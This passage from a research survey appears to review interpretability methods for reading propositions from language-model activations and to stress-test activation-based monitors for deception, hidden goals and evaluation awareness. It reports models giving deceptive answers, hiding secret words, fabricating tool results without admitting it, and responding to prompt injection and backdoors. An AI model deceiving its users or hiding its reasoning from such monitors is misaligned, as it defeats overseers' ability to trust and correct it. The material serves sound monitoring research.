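where Z_s and Z_t are their activations at layer 15, U contains the 50 directions, and S contains the strength of each.

Suppose the subspace has only two directions, with strengths 2 and 1, and the text is "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Japan." The name probe finds Greg and Laura, and the country probe finds Italy and Japan. The numbers in brackets are invented positions in the subspace. The value of d is 4 times the product of the first numbers, plus the product of the second numbers.

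| | Greg (1, 1) | Laura (−1, 1) | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (2, 1) | 9 | −7 | LivesIn(Greg, Italy) |
| Japan (−1, 2) | −2 | 6 | LivesIn(Laura, Japan) |

For each country, the decoder picks the name with the higher score. It returns LivesIn because Italy and Japan are countries, and never checks for the words "lives in".

### Accuracy on stories and translations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, with three facts each. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the sentences as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked the probed model questions like "What is the occupation of John?" and limited its answers to words of the right category.

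Overlap in the table below is the number of propositions in both the decoded set and the correct set, divided by the number of distinct propositions across the two sets. If the correct set has six propositions and the decoded set contains five of them plus one wrong one, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Overlap, probes | Overlap, prompting | All six right, probes | All six right, prompting |
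|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| English stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.99 | 0.49 | 98% | 7% |
| English stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.90 | 0.48 | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.76 | 0.51 | 24% | 6% |
| Spanish stories, model with a backdoor | 0.68 | 0.00 | 9% | 0% |

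Under ordinary conditions, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes. Many of the probes' mistakes in Spanish come from failing to detect words rather than pairing them wrongly. The food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

A plain word search could find the names and countries in the English texts, so pairing them correctly is better evidence of what the model represents. When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. This is the expected score if every word is found but half are paired wrongly, because three correct propositions out of six leave three shared among nine distinct ones.

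The researchers used separate examples of the stories and translations to choose the probes' thresholds, so both kinds of text were not entirely new to the decoder. They got mostly similar results with Llama-2-13b-chat, but it shares a base model with Tulu.

### When the model answers wrongly

The lower rows of the table are the main argument for using these probes as monitors. In the prompt injection test, the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. This halved the overlap for prompting but hardly affected the probes. In the backdoor test, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. The model then got nothing right, but the probes still recovered most of the facts, though fewer than before.

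The third test, for gender bias, checked whether the model assigned genders correctly when a text described, for example, a male nurse and a female chief executive. The probes were much less biased than the model's answers, but they too were less accurate when the genders went against the stereotype. Bias therefore seems to affect how the model ties facts together as well as how it answers.

These attacks are mild. The instruction "Always answer the opposite" changes how the model should reply but not how it should interpret the text, and the researchers didn't try to fool the probes directly.

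*Legible Failures* offers related evidence from newer models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, though it decodes single name-task pairings rather than sets of propositions. Each prompt assigned eight tasks to eight names and then added random filler. When a model named the wrong task, a linear probe found the right one about 32% of the time on average across 14 models, with a range of 8% to 65%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

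In a separate setup, pushing activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, but made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. Disagreement between the probe and the model predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, but not clearly better than the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and requires no probe.

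A correct probe reading beside a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the right information on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why in a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the right answer is A half the time and B the other half. The model always gives A a logit of 0, and gives B a logit of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It always answers "A", but anyone who sees both logits can tell which answer is right.

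They tested this possibility on the errors of a fully trained Pythia-1.4B. A decoder trained on the model's final activation did not detectably outperform one trained on the logits for the possible answers. The test was small, with 193 errors and one new prompt format, but it suggests that a monitor should compare a probe with a decoder of the logits before concluding that the activations contain information the logits lack. The same applies to the propositional probes, because if a text mentions two countries and the model reliably names the wrong one, a monitor can infer the right one from the model's answer alone.

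### Limits of the decoder

The decoder can return only the words and relations on its lists. Chalmers therefore calls it "highly regimented" and suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders, which could supply concepts that nobody listed in advance.

The attribute's category determines the relation, so each category can have only one. If Greg was born in Italy and lives in Japan, the decoder would return LivesIn for both countries. It would probably also return LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for "Greg has never lived in Italy", because that sentence still pairs him with the country. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tested no negated sentences.

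The decoder also has no way to represent agents and patients, because the similarity formula is symmetric and d(doctor, nurse) always equals d(nurse, doctor).

Even simple pairings depend partly on word order. The researchers tested texts that introduce Alice and Bob as friends, then say where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does. The decoder got both people right 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected for random pairing and 0% for matching by order alone. Most of its mistakes assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76%. In a text about three people, the similarity scores also didn't clearly separate the second and third, even though swaps within the subspace worked for them.

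### Pieces of a fuller decoder

There doesn't seem to be a published extension of propositional probes that handles negation, agent and patient roles, or attitudes, or a replication of the full method on a newer family of models. Other research has found some possible components:

- **Relations.** The relation index that Dai and colleagues decoded from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B could distinguish Greg's birthplace from his home, if one knew which relation each index stood for.
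- **Negation.** The direction that Zhou and colleagues found at negated words could tell a decoder that "not" applies nearby, but they didn't test it on texts with several claims.
- **Roles.** In most of the small models that Griffiths and Musolesi trained, agents formed a partly separate cluster in the activations, but most other roles overlapped.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* extends decoding to facts that change over time. After each sentence, its decoder estimates where every person is and who holds each object. It then uses a fixed rule to place each held object with its holder and leave every other object where it was. With Qwen2.5-7B's activations, this method was 98% accurate, compared with 52% for a similar decoder trained directly on the objects' locations. But the earlier control with raw word vectors suggests that the decoder may be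 computing the facts itself.

Changes and exceptions may also be hard to decode because the model does not represent them in a form that probes can read. *Legible Failures* found that probes on Pythia-1.4B had little success with wrong answers when a later instruction had replaced a pairing or the pairing applied only in a stated part of the text. Someone who combined the components above would therefore still have to show that a probe can read the updated or restricted claim from the model.

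### Beliefs, or a record of the text

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt describe the decoded propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage. This description meets the information criterion fairly well, because the propositions still match the passage when it is reworded or translated. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) warns that word co-occurrences alone carry a lot of information about the world, so successful decoding may not require a world model. That objection has less force here because Feng and colleagues paired names and countries at random, so no association learned in training could reveal that Greg lives in Italy.

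Part of the claim also meets the use criterion. The researchers found the binding subspace through its effect on the model's answers, and swapping the tags within it changed those answers. They didn't test the word probes this way, or the model while it was giving wrong answers. A model told to answer the opposite may first work out that Greg lives in Italy and then avoid saying so. If it does, swapping the tags should change its wrong answer too.

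However, these tests only involved answering questions about the text. A belief that Greg lives in Italy should also affect plans and other inferences, such as which language to write to him in.

It therefore seems safer to treat the decoder's output as a record of what the text says, which the model can use to answer questions. Researchers could test whether the output also reflects what the model believes by using texts that mention a claim without asserting it, such as "Laura wrongly thinks that Greg lives in Italy." A decoder of the model's beliefs should leave out LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The current one would probably return either LivesIn(Greg, Italy) or LivesIn(Laura, Italy), depending on which name scored higher.

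## Tests of feature lists, word lists and free-text descriptions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a list of names and relations drawn up in advance, as propositional probes do. An SAE returns a set of learned features, the Jacobian lens a list of words, and an NLA a few sentences of English. Only the sentences can use grammar to state who did what to whom, although a single feature or word could mark a role.

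### Features for a name in a role

An SAE could learn one feature for the doctor as agent and another for the doctor as patient, which Wattenberg and Viégas would call echo features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Munigety trained a 1,024-feature SAE on layer-9 activations at the last word of 2,000 prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient (30 to 52 on average) and barely active when they were the giver (0 to 7).

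These look like features for "Mary as recipient", but features for "about to write Mary" would behave the same way, because the recipient's name is always the next word in these prompts. The attention head that contributes most to the answer is also in layer 9. Prompts that continue past the recipient's name could distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also couldn't reveal features for relations, because every prompt was about giving.

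The model uses these features but doesn't depend on them. Removing one name's feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. With 15 features removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Among the ten features that Munigety studied most closely, those that separated givers from recipients most sharply tended to have less effect when removed (r = −0.56). Sid's feature was 321 times as active for recipients as for givers, but removing it lowered the preference by only 0.34 logits. Jane's was 19 times as active for recipients, and removing it lowered the preference by 1.16 logits.

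Rewording the prompt as "it was Tom who handed a book to" left the features active but reduced the effect of removing them from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For eight names left out of the SAE's training, other features were active instead, and some of these responded to several names. For example, the same feature was the most active one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A monitor that used only the original features could therefore miss these people.

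Munigety also tested the features as monitors, and they reached an AUROC of 1. However, the negative examples didn't contain the name "Mary", so a feature that responded to the name in any role could have gotten the same score.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) measures how an early layer's format relates to the last layer's, which the logit lens takes to be the same. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one vector changes when one slightly changes each number in another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers calculated this table for the effect of each layer's activations on the last layer, and averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

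J_ℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, one calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the model's final matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because an activation's effect in one prompt reflects that prompt as well as the activation. Averaged over many prompts, the effect shows which words the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

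For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers, with "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine" in some of them. When they told the model to calculate 3² − 2 instead, the list at the same token changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. In both cases, the last few layers gave "edly", the next piece of text.

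The J-space is the part of an activation that can be reproduced by adding together a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations but strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then replaced that item's representation with another's. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, which holds about 93% of the variation.

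Other researchers have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and describes the J-lens as probably a useful but limited tool. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in 33 of the 34 layers tested. The J-lens may work better in larger models.

### What a word list leaves out

The J-lens's developers warn that it treats the J-space as a flat collection of concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. This follows from the formula, in which each word's score is, apart from the rescaling, the product of the activation and one fixed vector. There is a vector for "doctor" but none for "doctor as agent", so a role can appear only as another word on the list. On sentences about who treated whom, Dawlah and colleagues found grammatical terms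 such as "Passive", "noun" and "pronoun" among the top words for one model, but "Passive" describes the sentence without identifying the agent.

Word lists have the same problem with attitudes. The researchers told models either to think about something or to ignore it while copying unrelated text. With no instruction, the word for that thing almost never came top of the list. It came top more often when models were told to ignore the thing, and more often still when they were told to think about it. More direct prohibitions such as "Don't think about X" suppressed the word less than "ignore" did, and just mentioning the concept could bring it up almost as often as an instruction to focus on it. So "orange" on the list could mean that the model is following an instruction to think about oranges or failing to follow an instruction not to. A word such as "false" can indicate a stance, as Sutradhar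 and Roger found with false facts in the prompt, but if the prompt contains two claims, the list doesn't show which one is false.

A model can also use information that isn't in the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

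The J-lens can name only single-token concepts. It lists "prompt injection" as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes one way around this, which is to derive a direction from the text of a longer phrase and compare it with the activation. If the phrase could be a whole clause, a good test would be whether "the doctor treated the nurse" scores higher than "the nurse treated the doctor" on a sentence in which the doctor treated the nurse.

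### The R-lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. The calculation works backwards from the last layer, so errors can build up before it reaches the early ones. The R-lens, a later variant, simplifies the backward calculation. It treats as constants both the number by which each normalisation step divides the vector and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. Where an MLP multiplies two signals, the R-lens splits the credit evenly between them. The model's forward computation is unchanged, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the release page for both lenses.

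The R-lens often finds a concept at an earlier layer than the J-lens. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gives "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens gives it at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. The R-lens brought no benefit in the smallest models and the most benefit in the largest model tested. Removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate answer such as "Japan" usually harmed the model's final answer more than removing the J-lens direction.

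The R-lens also has one direction per token and returns a list of words, so it gives a cleaner bag of concepts. Dawlah and colleagues are mistaken in describing it as showing which relations are present.

### Roles in the J-space

Even if the word list can't display roles, the J-space might still contain them in a form that a probe could read. Dawlah and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the only one of the three with further training to follow instructions. They used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. They trained linear probes to identify a person's role from the activations about three-quarters of the way through each model.

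The experiment compared probes on four inputs: the full residual stream, its J-space part (a sum of up to 16 word directions), the remainder, and a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the J-space part. The random subspace controls for size, since a small part of the stream will contain less information about almost anything. The table gives probe accuracy at the end of the sentence; chance is 50%.

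| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Nearly all the role information is outside the J-space, which does slightly worse than a random subspace. Nonlinear probes didn't change this.

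The probes scored high only on pairs of nouns they had trained on. On a new pair, every probe at the end of the sentence scored below chance, with 28% for the full residual stream and 32% for the J-space. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the way they set up the test but don't identify the cause. At the noun, the full stream did somewhat better than chance on new pairs, while the J-space scored only 51% to 52%.

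In Qwen, the probe on the random subspace reached 71% on new pairs, compared with 59% for the probe on the full stream. A subspace can't contain information that the full stream lacks, so the full-stream probe had probably learned details of the training nouns. With only three pairs, it is hard to tell whether any of these probes found a general code for "agent". The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the J-space, because the random subspace uses the same directions for every sentence, while the J-space part combines different words each time, which could make it harder for a probe to use.

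The researchers asked "Who treated someone?" after the sentence. These models process text from left to right, so the activations the researchers probed couldn't reflect the question. In the adjective experiment, the label entered the J-space only when the question required it. Roles might also enter the J-space if the question came before the sentence. This matters for monitoring because a model that is planning an action may already be using the roles.

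### Steering and ablation

In their steering test, Dawlah and colleagues measured how much more likely each model was to name one person than the other when asked who did something. The score is log[P(doctor) / P(lawyer)], which is positive when "doctor" is the more likely answer. One question was "Who treated someone?"

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | 8.75 |
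| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

The average score is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that only makes the model more likely to say "doctor" should raise all four scores equally and leave the gap unchanged. A push that changes whom the model represents as the agent should mostly affect the last two sentences and shrink the gap.

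The researchers pushed activations along the average gradient of this preference, the direction that most directly changes the answer. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way raised the score by 0.94 and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.99, while a random push had almost no effect. But the gap changed no more than it did when they used a direction fitted for someone who wasn't in the sentence, so the push changed the model's answer without detectably changing who it represented as doing what. This held in all three models.

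However, a check on the editing method failed. Swapping the word directions for "doctor" and "nurse" should have made the model more likely to name the other person, but it raised that person's probability by less than 0.005 in all three models, below the researchers' required minimum of 0.05. Similar swaps worked well in the original J-lens study, where they covered every token position. Dawlah and colleagues edited only one position in one layer, so their edits may have been too weak.

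They also removed the ten most active word directions at the noun. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a comparison task, matching a participant to a professional description, stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace of the same size hardly lowered accuracy on the role questions. Two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, gave similar results. In Qwen, accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%.

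Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but it also did worse on the comparison task, so the researchers don't count this as damage specific to roles. They can't tell whether the clear result in Gemma-3-27B-IT comes from its size or its instruction training. Removing the J-space also harms a model's handling of roles even though probes find little role information there, which is odd. Perhaps the J-space holds something the model needs in order to use roles, such as the identity of the noun, and the roles themselves are elsewhere.

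### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in ordinary English. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
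2. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and tries to produce h again.

Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction:

loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

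This loss does not require z to be readable or true, so two additions keep it in English. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text leading up to each activation and writes a summary of what it imagines a language model would be thinking about, and both models learn from these summaries. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from departing far from their style.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

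FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### False specifics within true themes

The descriptions are often right about the subject of a text and wrong about the details. For a passage on Korean dynastic history, the NLA's description referred to a historical source that the passage didn't mention. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model judged 64% of claims about themes to be true, but only 28% of claims about particular entities and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking specific claims by other methods.

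An NLA could often get a text's theme right ("the text is about medical treatment") but a detail wrong ("the doctor treated the nurse"). This is discouraging for anyone who wants to recover propositions.

The training objective may do little to correct such errors. In the earlier example of a vector with two numbers, the first number was 3 or −3 depending on the grammar, and the second was 1 or −1 depending on the roles. If the two vary independently, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. A description that captures the grammar but omits the roles reaches an FVE of 0.9, which is higher than the FVE of any of the Claude NLAs.

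A description can be false even if it allows perfect reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "the nurse treated the doctor" when the doctor had treated the nurse, and vice versa, the reconstructor could learn to undo the swap. It could do the same if the verbalizer always swapped "affirmed" and "denied".

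An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows that something like this can happen. Researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another whose initial training used deliberately false summaries from Claude. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim in the descriptions was true of the text.

| Summaries used at the start | FVE after training | Claims judged true, before reinforcement learning | Claims judged true, after |
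|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

One explanation is that most of the useful information is in a small part of the description. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie. An NLA whose initial summaries contained only the final paragraph, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can use.

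The training did remove some additions unrelated to the activation. When the researchers ended every initial summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. A useless sentence wastes space in a limited description, but a false sentence doesn't if it helps to identify the activation.

The model was small, and the researchers used a fifth of the usual number of documents. Even their ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages probably don't apply to the best NLAs. The comparison still shows that a high FVE is poor evidence that a description is true.

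### Training for truth

Directly rewarding true claims seems to make natural language autoencoders (NLAs) more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training steps in which a language model judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. In NLAs for Qwen3-8B, this substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. The judge checks only what the text can confirm, so this training can't directly reward an NLA for reporting something that Qwen3-8B represents as true but the text doesn't state.

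Bazzani and Mossing also found that results on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps of training, but two then got worse while reconstruction kept improving. One tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and the other whether Qwen could work out from the descriptions when a book was written. Information that helps a human reader may not be what most improves reconstruction.

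### Do NLAs read the activation?

A common objection to free-text readouts is that the describing model may reproduce the nearby text and comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. It would be a serious problem for propositions, because a describing model that recovered the words "the doctor treated the nurse" could work out who treated whom even if the original model had not.

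NLAs find some things that text inversion can't explain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that others had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of these models, the description revealed the word. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text contained no clue to the word.

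That is still recovery of a single concept. The same study came closer to testing structure by using word analogies. The researchers took the activations for words such as "king", "man" and "woman", and had NLAs for four models describe

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

The descriptions mentioned the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to both the concepts and the sign of each term. But subtracting "man" isn't the same as denying a claim about a man. The test also can't show whether NLA descriptions capture roles, because addition ignores order. And the sum may lie close to the ordinary activation for "queen", in which case the verbalizer only had to name the nearest concept.

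### Attitudes in free text

Research on attitudes has gone somewhat further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs appeared more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. They became more frequent when the researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations, and tended to become less frequent when the prompts were more realistic. The researchers conclude that NLAs can detect this kind of awareness, but not how confident the model is.

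Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same changes, even though it isn't a belief about being tested. The control results illustrate how easily a topic can be mistaken for an attitude. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers took NLA descriptions of an activation in the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the model forms a belief about the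 situation before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the internal state could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

Both readings fit the result. The edit also replaced one concept with another, so it doesn't show that an NLA can handle a change of structure. The same method could test this by changing "the doctor treated the nurse" to "the nurse treated the doctor" in a description and checking whether the model then names the other person.

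Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions indicate that a model is making something up. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented passages could include phrases like "mock license records", which seem to express a stance towards the model's own claim. But the test used only invented results, so it doesn't show how often such phrases would appear in descriptions of genuine ones. The scores also varied greatly between training runs.

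Free-text descriptions are also hard to interpret because a second model, the verbalizer, writes them and has its own tendencies. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results in which the explanations drew on the verbalizer's own process rather than that of the model under study. If a description states that the model "suspects a trick", the suspicion may be the verbalizer's inference.

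### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of writing an open description. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers give a language model a question and some placeholder tokens, and add the activations to the model's own vectors at those tokens. They train the model on examples with known answers, after which it can answer new questions. One could ask an oracle who treated whom, or whether the model that produced the activation represents "the nurse left" as true.

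Activation oracles' answers are not very reliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness as important problems and say that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. Their training changes made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer, which an NLA's fixed prompt doesn't do. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles failing to report a concept that the activation contains.

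Some researchers already ask oracles about attitudes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers present the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last, and compare the logits of the two answers. This controls for the order of the options, but it doesn't distinguish a belief about being tested from text that merely discusses tests.

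No published study seems to have tested NLAs or activation oracles on controlled sentences that differ only in roles, negation or attitude. Dawlah and colleagues suggest running their role test on a trained NLA that is already available for Gemma-3-27B-IT. A fuller test would use sets of sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse", "The nurse treated the doctor", "The doctor did not treat the nurse" and "The porter wrongly thinks that the doctor treated the nurse". A readout that captures propositions and attitudes should describe all four differently.

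An oracle that receives one activation for each word gets the nouns in order, so it could work out the roles itself, even from raw word vectors. Giving it a single activation from the end of the sentence would be a stricter test, because it could then tell the first two sentences apart only if the model had already combined the words in a way that preserved their order or roles.

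## Tests of monitors for deception and hidden goals

To detect the proposition "I am deceiving this user", a monitor would have to identify who is deceiving whom. Most monitors built on activations produce something simpler, a single score for each response, which their developers hope will be high when the model is lying. But a high score could also reflect a topic, a tone or an instruction that often accompanies lies.

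### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a deception probe that later studies often use for comparison. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and replicate the method in *Did you lie?* (2026). To train the probe, researchers give a model the same factual statements after instructing it to be honest and after instructing it to be dishonest, then fit a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish the two cases. They score a new response by averaging the classifier's output over the response's tokens. Because the statements are the same in both cases, the classifier can learn only from the effect of the instruction, not from the statements' truth or wording.

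In one test scenario, the model plays a trading assistant that may have used inside information and has to answer to its boss. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

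Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the corrected probe would flag about 73 of them, along with 999 honest ones.

Lowering a probe's false-alarm rate can greatly reduce how much deception it catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified runs with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. Gemini generated the runs, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only signs of falsification in the text, not what Gemini believed.

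In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on responses that resemble deception but aren't meant to deceive. In these responses, a model answered sarcastically, gave only wrong answers as a game, spoke as a medieval peasant, or recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged them. According to Gupta and colleagues, the probes' developers acknowledge that the probes may detect topics related to deception rather than deception itself.

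### Truth and obedience

A control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that these probes may mainly detect the instruction. They could still tell honest from dishonest instructions when the responses stated no answer and so contained no lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes from a study of 2,000 probes that probes trained this way detect "deceptive intent" rather than particular content. But given the control result, it is hard to tell whether they detect an intention to deceive or the instruction to do so.

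Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as the ordinary assistant and as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A detector could identify the false answers from the system prompt alone, so they also placed both the assistant's and the character's answers after the character's prompt. Another test put truth and obedience in conflict. For example, if the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is right but breaks the rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it.

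The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

| What the probe learned to distinguish | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
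| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest answers and lies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| True and false statements, including disobedient truths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first probe did well when the two answers followed different prompts, but scored slightly below chance when they followed the same one. The fourth avoided this problem because its training pairs shared a prompt, but it still failed almost completely when the true answer went against the instructions. The fifth comes closest to testing for the proposition itself. Its developers had found that it worked only with its direction reversed, and here it mostly ranked the characters' false answers as the honest ones.

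The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. They designed it to pass the obedience test, which makes its results on the characters more impressive. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

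The two sets of stress tests are also based on different standards for what a probe should do. Gupta and colleagues count it as a false alarm if a probe flags the medieval peasant, because the peasant isn't trying to mislead anyone. But von Klinski and colleagues count it as a failure if the probe misses a falsehood from the medieval physician, because the ordinary assistant wouldn't agree with what the physician says.

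### What makes a reply a lie

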